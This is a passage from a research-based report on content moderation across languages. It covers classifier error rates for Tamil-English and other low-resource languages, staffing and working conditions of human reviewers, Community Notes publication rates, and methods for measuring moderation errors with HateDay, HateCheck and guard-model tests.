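| Harmless posts flagged, per 10,000 harmless posts | 690 | 1,040 | 600 |
| Hateful posts allowed, per 10,000 hateful posts | 400 | 110 | 90 |

Mixing Tamil and English more than doubled the number of reviews and increased wrongful flags by half. The decision changed for 26.5 percent of posts in the mixed version. For example, the system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous", which means the same thing. When posts were entirely in Tamil, nearly two-thirds scored between the thresholds, where the model's confidence was too low for a decision either way.

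The system allowed fewer hateful posts in the mixed version than in English. But most of those it had wrongly allowed in English went to review in the mixed version, rather than being flagged outright. If the platform leaves posts up while they wait for review, people can still see them.

The overall review rate probably understates the extra work on a real platform. The study's figures imply that about half the test posts were hateful, while on most platforms nearly all posts are harmless. They also imply that the system sent about 16 percent of harmless posts to review in English and about 40 percent in the Tamil-English version.

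The choice of model also matters. MetaHateBERT, used without further training, wrongly flagged 2.9 percent of harmless posts in English and 43.6 percent in Tamil-English. Another model, HateBERT, sent every post to review in both versions, so it was consistent across languages but useless for deciding which posts needed review.

These figures don't estimate error rates on a real platform. Language models wrote the English posts, and software produced the mixed versions. The researchers inspected a sample of 500 pairs and removed about a quarter of the generated examples, so the test may contain too few of the messy posts that people write. They tested only one language pair, and mBERT is much older than the models large platforms can now use. The study still shows what can happen when a company tunes a system on English and uses it unchanged elsewhere.

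The obvious solution is to set a separate threshold for each language, which the researchers deliberately didn't do. Setting these thresholds requires labelled posts in every language. At the rate of hate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, speakers of a language would have to read about 120,000 randomly chosen posts to find 350 hateful ones. They could read far fewer if the platform sampled more heavily from posts with high scores and corrected for this when calculating error rates.

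New thresholds also can't help much if the model gives hateful and harmless Tamil posts similar scores. Outsiders can seldom check whether this is happening. In the European Union's standardised transparency reports, only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X broke down classifier performance by language, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026).

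### Sending disagreements to review

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no retraining. The system scores the English and mixed versions of a post. If both lead to the same decision, it follows that decision; otherwise, it sends the post to a reviewer. The researchers compared this with a rule that scores only one version and sends the post to a reviewer if the model's confidence is below 0.965. The table shows the results for Tamil-English posts, with the same denominators as before.

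| Rule | Sent to review | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds | 2,970 | 1,040 | 110 |
| Review disagreements | 3,550 | 460 | 30 |
| Review low confidence | 4,170 | 320 | 160 |

Reviewing disagreements cut wrongful flags by more than half and let through fewer hateful posts, but it required 580 more reviews per 10,000 posts. For Tamil posts, this reduced wrongful flags from 600 to 140 and raised reviews from 6,370 to 6,750.

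However, the system in the experiment had the original English version of every post, which a platform wouldn't have. A platform would have to translate each post, and translation can remove the insult, as it did with the Tamil "9" comment. If the English version were reliable, the second score would also be less necessary, because the platform could classify that version alone and send only 1,380 posts to review, though it would make more automatic mistakes. The rule is therefore most useful when translations can reveal a problem but aren't reliable enough to use alone. The researchers didn't test it with real translations or measure what they would cost.

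All these rules work only if reviewers can keep up. Moderators described to Elswah and colleagues a quota of 700 to 1,000 items per person per day. At that pace, a service with a million posts a day would need 138 to 197 reviewers at the English review rate, 297 to 424 at the Tamil-English rate and 637 to 910 at the Tamil rate. A real platform would send a smaller share of posts to review, but if the pattern held, the languages with the weakest classifiers would need the most reviewers per post.

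### Who reviews the posts

The Center for Democracy & Technology's study of Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua is the most detailed recent account of reviewers in low-resource languages. Elswah and colleagues interviewed 69 people between March 2024 and April 2025, including moderators, company policy staff, digital rights specialists and creators. They surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and held four roundtables with 39 language technology specialists. They also ran focus groups in North Africa with 25 creators and users.

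The survey used a convenience sample. The interviews are better evidence of how moderation works, but the moderators who agreed to talk may not be typical. Many had contracts that barred them from naming the platform they worked for.

Most of these moderators worked for outsourcing companies. Teleperformance supplied TikTok and Meta with moderators for Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili and Quechua. Concentrix moderated Maghrebi Arabic for TikTok, and Sama moderated Swahili for Meta. The researchers couldn't identify the companies that moderated Tamil.

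Some moderators had answered advertisements for "customer service" or "data annotation" and learned what the job was only in training. Training usually lasted two weeks and used mostly Western examples, such as posts from American celebrities' pages. It ended with a dialect test and a policy test, which moderators described as easy.

A quota of 700 to 1,000 items leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each one in an eight-hour shift without breaks. Missing the quota could reduce a moderator's pay. Some moderators had to take wellbeing breaks out of their one-hour daily break, even after watching something traumatic. These conditions give moderators a strong reason not to look up a slang term or ask a colleague about a dialect, even when they need to.

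Companies also assigned people to dialects they didn't know well. Tunisian moderators could receive posts from the Gulf. In East Africa, outsourcing companies mostly hired people from the country where they had an office, to avoid visa problems. As a result, Kenyans reviewed most of the Swahili posts, including those from Tanzania. Some companies expected a few Quechua speakers to cover all varieties of the language, and the same people reviewed Spanish posts from across South America. Swahili moderators also had to review English posts from the United States, Britain and Canada.

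In the Tamil study, some moderators received posts that software had translated into English, and nobody told them the original language. They therefore didn't know to ask a Tamil speaker to check a strange sentence. In a survey described in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English speakers who read translations of Mandarin posts judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers who read the originals.

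Matching moderators to regions helps only if they can also apply the right rules. TikTok divided the Middle East and North Africa into three regions (it recently merged two of them) and adapted some policies to each. Moderators had to remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. Several moderators said they often forgot which rule applied in which region. Local rules can also keep people from challenging local norms, such as those on women's rights.

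JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, moderates Swahili posts according to the country they come from and relies mainly on human moderators. Elswah and colleagues considered this approach promising, but the platform has only about three million users. A company the size of Meta would need many more moderators in many more countries to do the same.

### Reviewer numbers by language

EU law requires the largest platforms to report how many reviewers they have for each official EU language, so the requirement does not cover languages such as Tamil, Swahili and Quechua. INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, compared reports that Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube published between December 2024 and April 2025. All four platforms included tables of reviewers by language, which showed very limited capacity in smaller languages.

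A count of moderators is of little use without the number of posts they have to cover. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the two and finds large differences between languages. The table gives the study's figures for X, as reported by The Media Leader, a trade publication.

| Language on X | Reviewers relative to the number of posts (English = 100) |
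|---|---|
| English | 100 |
| Portuguese | 9 |
| Arabic | 7 |
| Spanish | 7 |

Italian and Bulgarian had similar numbers of reviewers on X, although Italian had 78 times as many posts. Some official languages had no reviewers on X. These languages accounted for an average of 31 percent of tweets in the countries where they are official, according to a summary of *Language Disparities*. YouTube had proportionally more reviewers for most of the languages it covered than for English.

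These comparisons are approximate. Meta and TikTok said that moderators outside the EU also cover shared languages such as English, Spanish and Portuguese, according to *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), from the research group DFRLab. Some moderators inside the EU work on Turkish and Arabic. A count of EU staff can therefore be too low for Spanish and provide no information about Arabic.

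### How much hate could these reviewers catch?

Tonneau and colleagues estimated what X's reported staff could achieve if they always read the most important posts first. In their simulation, software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how many likes, replies and shares they got in their first ten minutes. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the day ends. The share of tweets they can read is

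(M × r × h) / (k × V)

The share of a day's tweets that reviewers can check is Mrh/(kV), where M is the number of reviewers, r is the number of tweets each one reads per hour, h is the hours each one works per day, k is the number of people who check each tweet, and V is the number of tweets per day. The researchers assumed that each reviewer reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three people check each tweet, which comes to about 267 fully checked tweets per reviewer per day. At that rate, 100 reviewers could check 2.7 percent of the tweets in a language with a million tweets a day.

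The researchers took reviewer numbers from X's first EU report, from autumn 2023, and assumed that 31 percent of the reviewers worked on hate speech. On average across six languages, these reviewers could have prevented 24.5 percent of exposure to hate, measured by early engagement with hateful tweets, but the results differed sharply between languages. The table also shows each language's share of all tweets and its best classifier's average precision, which would be 1 if every hateful tweet ranked above every non-hateful tweet.

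| Language | Share of tweets | Average precision | Exposure to hate prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.6% | 0.11 | Substantial |
| Spanish | 6.7% | 0.28 | Close to zero |
| Arabic | 6.6% | 0.08 | Close to zero |
| Portuguese | 5.4% | 0.21 | Close to zero |
| French | 1.6% | 0.31 | Substantial |
| German | 0.7% | 0.12 | Substantial |

X had too few reviewers for the number of tweets in Spanish and Portuguese. Poor classifiers can't explain the results in those languages, because the software ranked hateful tweets better in them than in English or German. Arabic had both a poor classifier and too few reviewers. About 1,000 reviewers working on hate speech could have prevented most exposure in German, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many. X reported no reviewer numbers for Turkish or Indonesian, the other two languages in the study.

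Preventing 80 percent of exposure in all eight languages would take about 21,700 reviewers and cost 7.9 percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue. If one person checked each tweet and read 200 an hour, the work would take about 3,600 reviewers and cost 1.3 percent of revenue. These estimates include only wages, and the cheaper version would presumably lead to more mistakes.

The plan is feasible because about 11 percent of hateful tweets received 80 percent of the early engagement with hate, while two-thirds received none. The simulation ranks each language's tweets separately. A platform that ranked posts in all languages together by engagement would probably push those from small communities to the bottom of the queue, even if everyone in those communities had seen them.

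Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how companies use their resources, not because of technical limits. This explanation fits Spanish and Portuguese well but is less convincing for Turkish, where the best classifier had an average precision of only 0.02, so reviewers would have to read many harmless tweets to find each hateful one.

The simulation also measures only what reviewers could do. When the researchers checked the real tweets five months later, 20.4 percent of the hateful ones had disappeared, including any that users had deleted themselves. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than others, and the researchers found no clear difference between languages. English had far more reviewers per tweet, but that doesn't seem to have led to much more removal of hate. More Spanish reviewers would help only if X also told them to look for hate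 and act on it.

The tweets date from September 2022 and the reviewer numbers from a year later, after Twitter had cut staff. The simulation also assumes that reviewers act quickly and judge correctly. Its results are better evidence of differences between languages than of how much hate X's moderators catch today.

### Replacing reviewers with language models

Platforms have been moving away from human review. TikTok's owner cut hundreds of jobs in 2024 as it shifted towards AI moderation, according to a Reuters report that Tonneau and colleagues cite. By 2026, language models had reportedly replaced half of Meta's requests for human review. Elswah and colleagues found that outsourced moderators increasingly label data to train automated systems instead of deciding individual cases. None of these reports breaks the changes down by language, so they can't show whether small languages lost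 more reviewers than English did.

Reviewers who read only the top 3.2 percent of tweets by score, where Tonneau and colleagues found half the hateful tweets, would get 320 of every 10,000. About 15 of those would be hateful, so a reviewer would read around 21 tweets to find each one. A language model could help most with this tedious part of the job, saving a lot of time by clearing the plainly harmless tweets.

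But the remaining tweets are difficult. Merely rude tweets made up 38 percent of the top 0.5 percent by score, and others quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it. GPT-5.1's precision is so low that letting it make the final decisions would remove a great deal of legitimate speech, though newer models may do better. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using AI to choose what human reviewers read first and leaving the decisions to the reviewers.

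A model is also a less reliable check on the classifier than a person if it tends to make the same mistakes. If both learned mostly from English, they may misread the same Tamil insult, and their agreement would make the mistake look like a safe decision. A Tamil-speaking reviewer would be more likely to notice it. Reviewers' decisions also provide new training examples, so a company that stops employing Tamil speakers will have fewer ways to find out that its model doesn't recognize newer slang.

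Before replacing reviewers in a language with a model, a platform could have native speakers and the model independently judge the same few thousand posts from the real queue.

### Crowd-written notes in small languages

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, relies on volunteers. They write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. To estimate who usually disagrees, the software predicts each rating as

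μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

μ is a constant, i(rater) measures how generous the rater usually is, and i(note) measures how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The two f values place the rater and the note on a rough left-right political scale. If both are on the same side, the product of their f values is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. A note that only one side likes can therefore get many good ratings without a high i(note), the number X uses to decide whether to publish it.

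This keeps a single political group from taking over, but it requires enough raters on both sides. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) examined what happens when raters are few. They rebuilt the basic model from 212.9 million public ratings of 2.3 million notes and looked for notes in Greek script. They found only 1,921, or 0.08 percent of the total, and X had published 149 of them. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes.

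X published 7.76 percent of the Greek notes and 10.85 percent of all notes. To see whether a shortage of ratings explained this gap, the researchers grouped notes by number of ratings and calculated what the Greek publication rate would be if Greek notes were distributed across those groups like all notes. The table shows the results for several language groups.

| Language group | Notes published | After adjusting for number of ratings |
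|---|---|---|
| All notes | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Greek | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Hindi | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Arabic | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Korean | 14.19% | 22.83% |
| Japanese | 14.70% | 13.45% |

After the adjustment, the Greek rate was no longer below the overall rate. Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that the main problem is a lack of raters, not a rule that treats Greek notes unfairly. But X published a larger share of Korean notes than Greek ones, even though Korean had fewer notes and a lower median number of ratings, so a small number of raters doesn't always mean a low publication rate.

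The adjustment also leaves some doubt about Greek. Greek notes with fewer than 100 ratings were less likely to be published than other notes with similar numbers of ratings. The overall gap closed because Greek notes with at least 100 ratings were published unusually often. For example, X published 30.7 percent of those with 100 to 499 ratings, compared with 17.7 percent of all notes in that range. Published notes may also attract more ratings because more people see them, so the number of ratings may be both a cause and a result of publication.

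The figures probably overstate how much these languages benefit from the system. Andreou and Sirivianos excluded notes with fewer than five ratings, which are probably more common where raters are scarce. They also counted notes, not posts, so the publication rate doesn't account for misleading Greek posts that never got a note. Because they identified Hindi by its Devanagari script, their Hindi figures leave out romanised notes.

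Across all languages, the most active 10 percent of raters gave 61.5 percent of the ratings. Lowering the publication requirement for small languages would get more notes published, but would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to control which ones appear. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters in those languages instead. They also suggest that machine translation could let speakers of other languages rate the notes, though a mistranslated note would mislead those raters just as a mistranslated post misleads a moderator.

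Meta has also adopted Community Notes, but its plans for Europe are unsettled. In a report on disinformation in the European Economic Area, it wrote that it was still evaluating how far its existing practices apply after the changes it announced in January 2025 (Meta, 2026). Even a well-staffed notes system would replace only part of what reviewers do. Notes can correct a false claim about an election, but platforms still need reviewers who understand Quechua to remove threats written in it.

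## Measuring error rates by language

To compare moderation across languages, researchers need two error rates for each language: the share of harmless posts that a system flags and the share of harmful posts that it misses. Measuring these rates requires a random sample of posts and people who speak the language well enough to label them. Testing the system on pairs of sentences that share words but differ in meaning can then help explain its mistakes.

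### Drawing and labelling a random sample

The sample has to be random because easier ways of finding posts distort the result. Researchers who search for slurs will find few of the coded insults that classifiers tend to miss, so recall will look too high. If they label only posts that the classifier flagged, they can calculate its precision but learn nothing about what it missed.

For *HATEDAY* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues sampled 240,000 tweets from a complete record of 24 hours on Twitter, starting on 21 September 2022, which held about 375 million tweets. After dropping retweets, they randomly chose 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). The record captured each tweet ten minutes after it was posted, so Twitter had little time to remove anything first.

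Even this sample isn't perfectly random within each language. The researchers sorted the tweets with automatic language identification, which may have put romanised or mixed-language tweets in the wrong group.

Three annotators labelled each set of 20,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. They followed a written definition instead of their own opinions, and practised on batches of 100 posts until they agreed closely enough. All three gave the same label to 93.4 percent of tweets, partly because most tweets are plainly harmless and easy to agree on. The three Arabic annotators came from Egypt, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates, so on a strongly dialectal tweet, two of them could outvote the one who understood it best.

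Some researchers now use language models as annotators to save money. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models label test cases in 13 language settings and kept only those on which at least four agreed. When native speakers checked a sample, they agreed with 81.6 percent of the labels on average. If a guard model disagrees with the labels in a tenth of cases, it is hard to know whether the model or the label is wrong in each. Discarding disputed cases also makes the test easier than real moderation.

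Every error rate needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of the sample. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases behind it, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The Kenyan sample in HateDay contained only 31 hateful tweets. If a classifier caught 25 of them, its recall would be 81 percent, with an interval of 64 to 91 percent. The Indian sample had 430 hateful tweets, so the same recall there would have an interval of 77 to 84 percent. Both samples contain 20,000 tweets, but recall is calculated only from the hateful ones, so total sample size is a poor guide to its precision.

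### Why prevalence matters

Prevalence is the share of all posts that are harmful. In HateDay, an average of 0.7 percent of tweets were hateful, or 70 in every 10,000. Suppose a classifier has 90 percent recall and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless posts. It catches 63 of the 70 hateful posts but also flags about 497 of the 9,930 others. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is therefore 63 out of roughly 560, or about 11 percent.

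The general formula is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate (the share of harmless posts flagged) and π is prevalence. The table applies it to the same classifier at different levels of prevalence.

| Setting | Hateful posts per 10,000 | Posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets in HateDay | 20 | 517 | 3.5% |
| Average in HateDay | 70 | 560 | 11.3% |
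| German tweets in HateDay | 100 | 585 | 15.4% |
| A test that is half hateful | 5,000 | 4,750 | 94.7% |

A company could truthfully advertise that its classifier had 95 percent precision on a balanced test, but about nine in ten of the classifier's flags would be wrong on a platform that bought it.

Raw error counts can mislead too. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a guard model's results on 29,053 chatbot responses in 17 languages, of which only 16.6 percent were unsafe. The model missed about 7.5 percent of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 6.1 percent of the safe ones. Because there were far more safe responses, it still produced about four times as many false alarms (1,482) as misses (360).

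Differences in the prevalence of hate speech can also create an apparent gap between languages. Mukherjee and Mathew propose dividing a model's F1 score in a low-resource language by its F1 score in English, so that 1 means equal performance. Suppose the classifier above has the same recall and false positive rate in both languages, but 0.7 percent of English posts are hateful and 0.2 percent of posts in the other language are. Its F1 scores would be 20.0 and 6.7, and the ratio would be 0.33. Mukherjee and Mathew warn that the ratio is useful only when the test datasets are similar.

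The measured prevalence of hate also depends on its definition. In a later study of tweets from the same day, Tonneau and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.29 percent. HateDay counted attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66 percent of hate in German. The later study followed Twitter's policy, which didn't protect political groups, and this probably accounts for much of the difference.

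### Ranking one day of tweets

Precision and recall both change with the threshold, so Tonneau and colleagues compared classifiers by average precision, which doesn't require one. To calculate it, researchers sort the posts from the highest score to the lowest. At each hateful post, they calculate what share of the posts so far are hateful, then they average those shares. If the only two hateful posts are first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and average precision is 75 percent. If the posts were in random order, average precision would be about the same as the share of all posts that are hateful, which in HateDay is 0.7 percent on average.

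The researchers tested Perspective API, up to five open classifiers per language and two small general language models. For each language, the table shows the best result with its margin of error and the number of labelled posts in public hate-speech datasets.

| Language | Labelled posts in public datasets | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 18,071 | 37.7% ± 6.0 |
| Spanish | 34,811 | 34.1% ± 6.2 |
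| German | 60,680 | 19.3% ± 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 43,222 | 14.5% ± 6.9 |
| Indonesian | 14,306 | 11.1% ± 5.9 |
| Arabic | 464,260 | 10.2% ± 5.6 |
| English | 590,142 | 10.1% ± 3.5 |
| Turkish | 115,408 | 6.5% ± 3.8 |

The five European languages average 23.1 percent and the other three average 9.3 percent. The researchers conclude that detection is especially poor outside European languages, but English scored about the same as Arabic, and French and Spanish account for most of the higher European average.

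English also has more labelled data than any other language in the table, and the three languages with the most labelled posts have the three lowest scores. Across the twelve samples, Tonneau and colleagues found that average precision had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the public datasets covered the groups that people attacked, but no clear relationship with the amount of data. For example, political hate was common in English tweets but rare in English datasets.

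That explanation is plausible but hard to test with these classifiers. Perspective had the best score in every language except German, and Google may not have trained it on the public datasets. Twelve samples are also very few for a correlation.

Differences in prevalence complicate the comparison further. About 1.0 percent of German tweets were hateful, compared with 0.4 percent of English tweets and 0.3 percent of Indonesian tweets. The German score is therefore about 19 times what a random order would get, the English score 25 times and the Indonesian score 37 times, which puts German last instead of first. These multiples aren't a fair measure either, because a perfect classifier could reach only 100 times the random score in German but about 333 times in Indonesian. The scores show that a moderator who read the highest-ranked tweets would find more hate in German than in Indonesian,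 but not that the software is worse at detecting hate in Indonesian.

Offensive language that wasn't hateful had a similar effect. Tweets of this kind outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Classifiers often confuse the two, so there were many more chances for error in Portuguese.

Results for English tweets also varied by country, which a platform would miss if it measured English only as a whole. The best average precision was 42.9 percent for tweets from India, where hate was most common, 30.9 percent for Nigeria, 12.3 percent for the United States and 9.1 percent for Kenya. In Nigeria, a classifier built by researchers for Nigerian tweets scored highest, while Perspective scored only 8.6 percent. That classifier had an advantage because the HateDay annotators used a definition of hate partly taken from its training instructions.

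The HateDay results can also be turned into a workload. The share of all posts that reviewers have to read is

recall × prevalence / precision

For the classifier in the earlier example, this is 0.90 × 0.007 / 0.113, or 5.6 percent of all posts. With the real classifiers, reviewers who read the top 1 percent of tweets would find only 20 to 40 percent of the hate in most samples. If they read the top 10 percent, which for English meant 5.1 million tweets a day, they would find 70 to 90 percent in most samples but only about 40 percent in Turkish.

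The models date from 2024 or earlier. The later study by Tonneau and colleagues used a larger set of labelled tweets and added GPT-5.1. Results were again especially poor in non-European languages, and English again scored below several other European languages. The tweets come from the same day and Perspective was again the best conventional classifier, so this isn't independent confirmation. Neither study covers the newest language models.

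### Sentences that share words but differ in meaning

A random sample shows how often a classifier fails but is less useful for finding out why, because each kind of mistake may appear only a few times. Functional tests, such as the Southeast Asian ones described earlier, provide many examples of each kind.

The original test of this type for hate speech, *HateCheck* (2020), is in English. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then chose 18 kinds of hateful sentence and 11 kinds of harmless sentence that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" is the harmless counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Most sentences come from templates with a gap for one of seven groups, so researchers can also check whether a classifier protects women and Muslims equally. Five annotators labelled each sentence, and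 the team dropped unclear cases, leaving 3,728.

The table shows results for two commercial tools, Perspective and SiftNinja, as they were in 2020.

| Kind of sentence | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike ("I hate [group]") | Hateful | 98.6% correct | 7.9% correct |
| Neutral mention ("I live with two [group]") | Harmless | 84.1% | 100% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |
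| Criticism that quotes hate | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |

SiftNinja did well on harmless sentences because it flagged very little of anything, including open hatred. Testing only harmless sentences would therefore make it look excellent. Perspective caught the hatred but also flagged people arguing against it.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers with experience of hate-speech research wrote the 36,582 cases. They started from the English sentences but changed idioms, slurs and target groups to suit each language, so the Hindi set includes lower-caste people as a target group. The Hindi sentences are in Latin letters, and the Arabic set has a separate test for Arabizi, the Latin letters and numerals people use to type Arabic in chats.

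The researchers then fine-tuned a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for hateful and harmless text, was 84.7 on ordinary Spanish test posts but only 69.5 on the Spanish functional tests. The model correctly labelled 81.4 percent of positive statements about protected groups in Italian but only 40.0 percent in Hindi. In Arabic, it correctly labelled 9.6 percent of replies that condemned hate without quoting it. It caught 60.9 percent of hate in Arabizi, compared with 85.6 percent of hate that used alternative Arabic spellings.

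The model tended to flag too much in Hindi and Arabic and too little in Spanish and Polish. Lowering its threshold for every language would help Polish speakers but remove even more harmless Arabic content. English thresholds caused similar problems for Tamil-English posts in the routing study.

Mixed-language text remains a weakness in these tests. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six kinds of multilingual case to a Hindi test, and every model it tested did very poorly on them. Ng and colleagues kept their Southeast Asian sentences mostly in one language and left code-switching for later work. On those sentences, OpenAI's o3 scored from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian, higher than any other model without fine-tuning. It is hard to tell from those scores how well o3 would handle the mixtures of Tagalog and English that are common online.

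Ng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model could improve its performance in one language and worsen it in another. After they trained Google's open model Gemma on social media posts, its score rose from 76.6 to 82.3 in Thai but fell from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin. A platform that updates its model to fix a problem in one language therefore needs to retest the others.

A good result on a functional test doesn't prove that a classifier works on live posts, though a bad one does reveal a real weakness. The test sentences are short and clear, without most of the ambiguity that makes moderation difficult. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, because the sentences aren't translations of one another. HateCheck has also been public for years, so newer models may have seen the answers in training.

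Functional tests also contain mostly hateful sentences, which raises average precision. Across the models in HateDay, mean average precision was 87.2 percent on HateCheck and 9.4 percent on the random tweets. Part of this drop occurs because about 70 percent of HateCheck sentences are hateful, so even a random order would score about 70 percent. The 9.4 percent figure is still the better guide to what a moderator's queue would look like.

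Some harms can't be identified from a single sentence. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present but may be grooming from an unknown adult writing to a 13-year-old. They found no public test in any language that pairs harmless and harmful contexts for the same message to cover grooming, coercion or scams.

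### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026 Sabadin and colleagues published the most detailed recent comparison of both kinds of error. They tested five systems on the English and multilingual versions of HateCheck. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard (0.6 and 8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard, a guard model trained for 17 languages.

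The test sentences fell into two groups. The harmless group included counter-speech, negated hate, ordinary swearing and neutral or positive mentions of protected groups. The hateful group contained only implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or open insults. Each language had about 140 of these. The table shows results for the two larger guard models in five of the eleven languages.

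| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: implicit hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Romanised Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard missed much less hate than Qwen3Guard in every language, but it flagged more than half of the harmless sentences. Both models missed far more hate in Arabic and romanised Hindi than in the other nine languages.

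Romanised Hindi has the lowest false positive rate for both models. A report that gave only false positives would make Hindi speakers look the most fairly treated, when the models were flagging less Hindi overall, both harmless and hateful. In the extreme case, the word list flagged no harmless sentences and missed all of the hate because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari.

The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to separate poor understanding from a badly chosen threshold. AUC is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1. Unlike average precision, AUC doesn't depend on how common hateful sentences are. The researchers compared it with the balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of the native speakers who had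 originally checked them.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Across the nine other languages, moving from the small Qwen3Guard to the large one raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81. Arabic barely improved, and romanised Hindi didn't improve at all. Changing the threshold would help little in either language, because the models' scores barely separate the two kinds of sentence. The native speakers could tell them apart, so the sentences were possible to judge.

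In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did clearly worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where annotators labelled 55 percent of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful. The human standard in French is low because people disputed the cases. HateCheck removed sentences that annotators disagreed about, which makes the English standard unusually high.

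The test also used the guard models outside their intended purpose, which is to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, not to find hate speech in posts. Sabadin and colleagues submitted each sentence as if it were a user's request. Flagging a sentence that quotes hate as unsafe might be reasonable in that setting, so the false positive rates are probably a poor guide to how a system built for social media would perform.

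This mismatch doesn't fully explain the misses. *SingGuard* (2026) tested guard models on prompts to chatbots in many languages. Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 score of 84.1 on one benchmark but 52.0 on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts collected in several languages. Some other models had high precision outside English only because they flagged so little, which sharply reduced their recall. The SingGuard team was promoting a competing model, but the pattern matches the Arabic and Hindi results.

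Sabadin and colleagues have a commercial interest too. One is the founder and chief executive of Tuteliq, which develops software to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, another is its chief scientific officer, and the third is an adviser. They argue that existing systems judge words and should judge behaviour instead, as Tuteliq's software does. They disclosed their ties to the company and didn't test its product. They also published their code and the result for every sentence, so other researchers can check the error rates. The test gives no evidence that a system that judges behaviour would do better.

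Mukherjee and Mathew's second measure, the equalised odds ratio, shows how hard it is to reduce results like these to one number. It divides the lower recall by the higher one, does the same for the false positive rates, and takes the smaller result. A score of 1 means a system treats both languages equally. For Qwen3Guard 8B in English and romanised Hindi, the recalls are 91.4 and 22.9 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.25 and reflects a real gap. For PolyGuard in English and Arabic, the score is 0.85, which looks good even though PolyGuard flagged more than 60 percent of harmless sentences in each language.

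### Gaps that appear by chance

Suppose a system wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless posts in each of ten languages, and researchers test 100 posts per language. By luck, it might flag 6 posts in one language and 15 in another. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that chance alone produces an expected gap of 9.2 percentage points between the languages with the lowest and highest measured error rates.

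With 100 posts per language, each measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve are on average about 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap is about 9.2 points. Adding languages widens the gap because there are more chances for an extreme result. Halving the gap takes four times as many posts per language.

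| Languages compared | 100 posts each | 200 posts each | 400 posts each | 800 posts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 points | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
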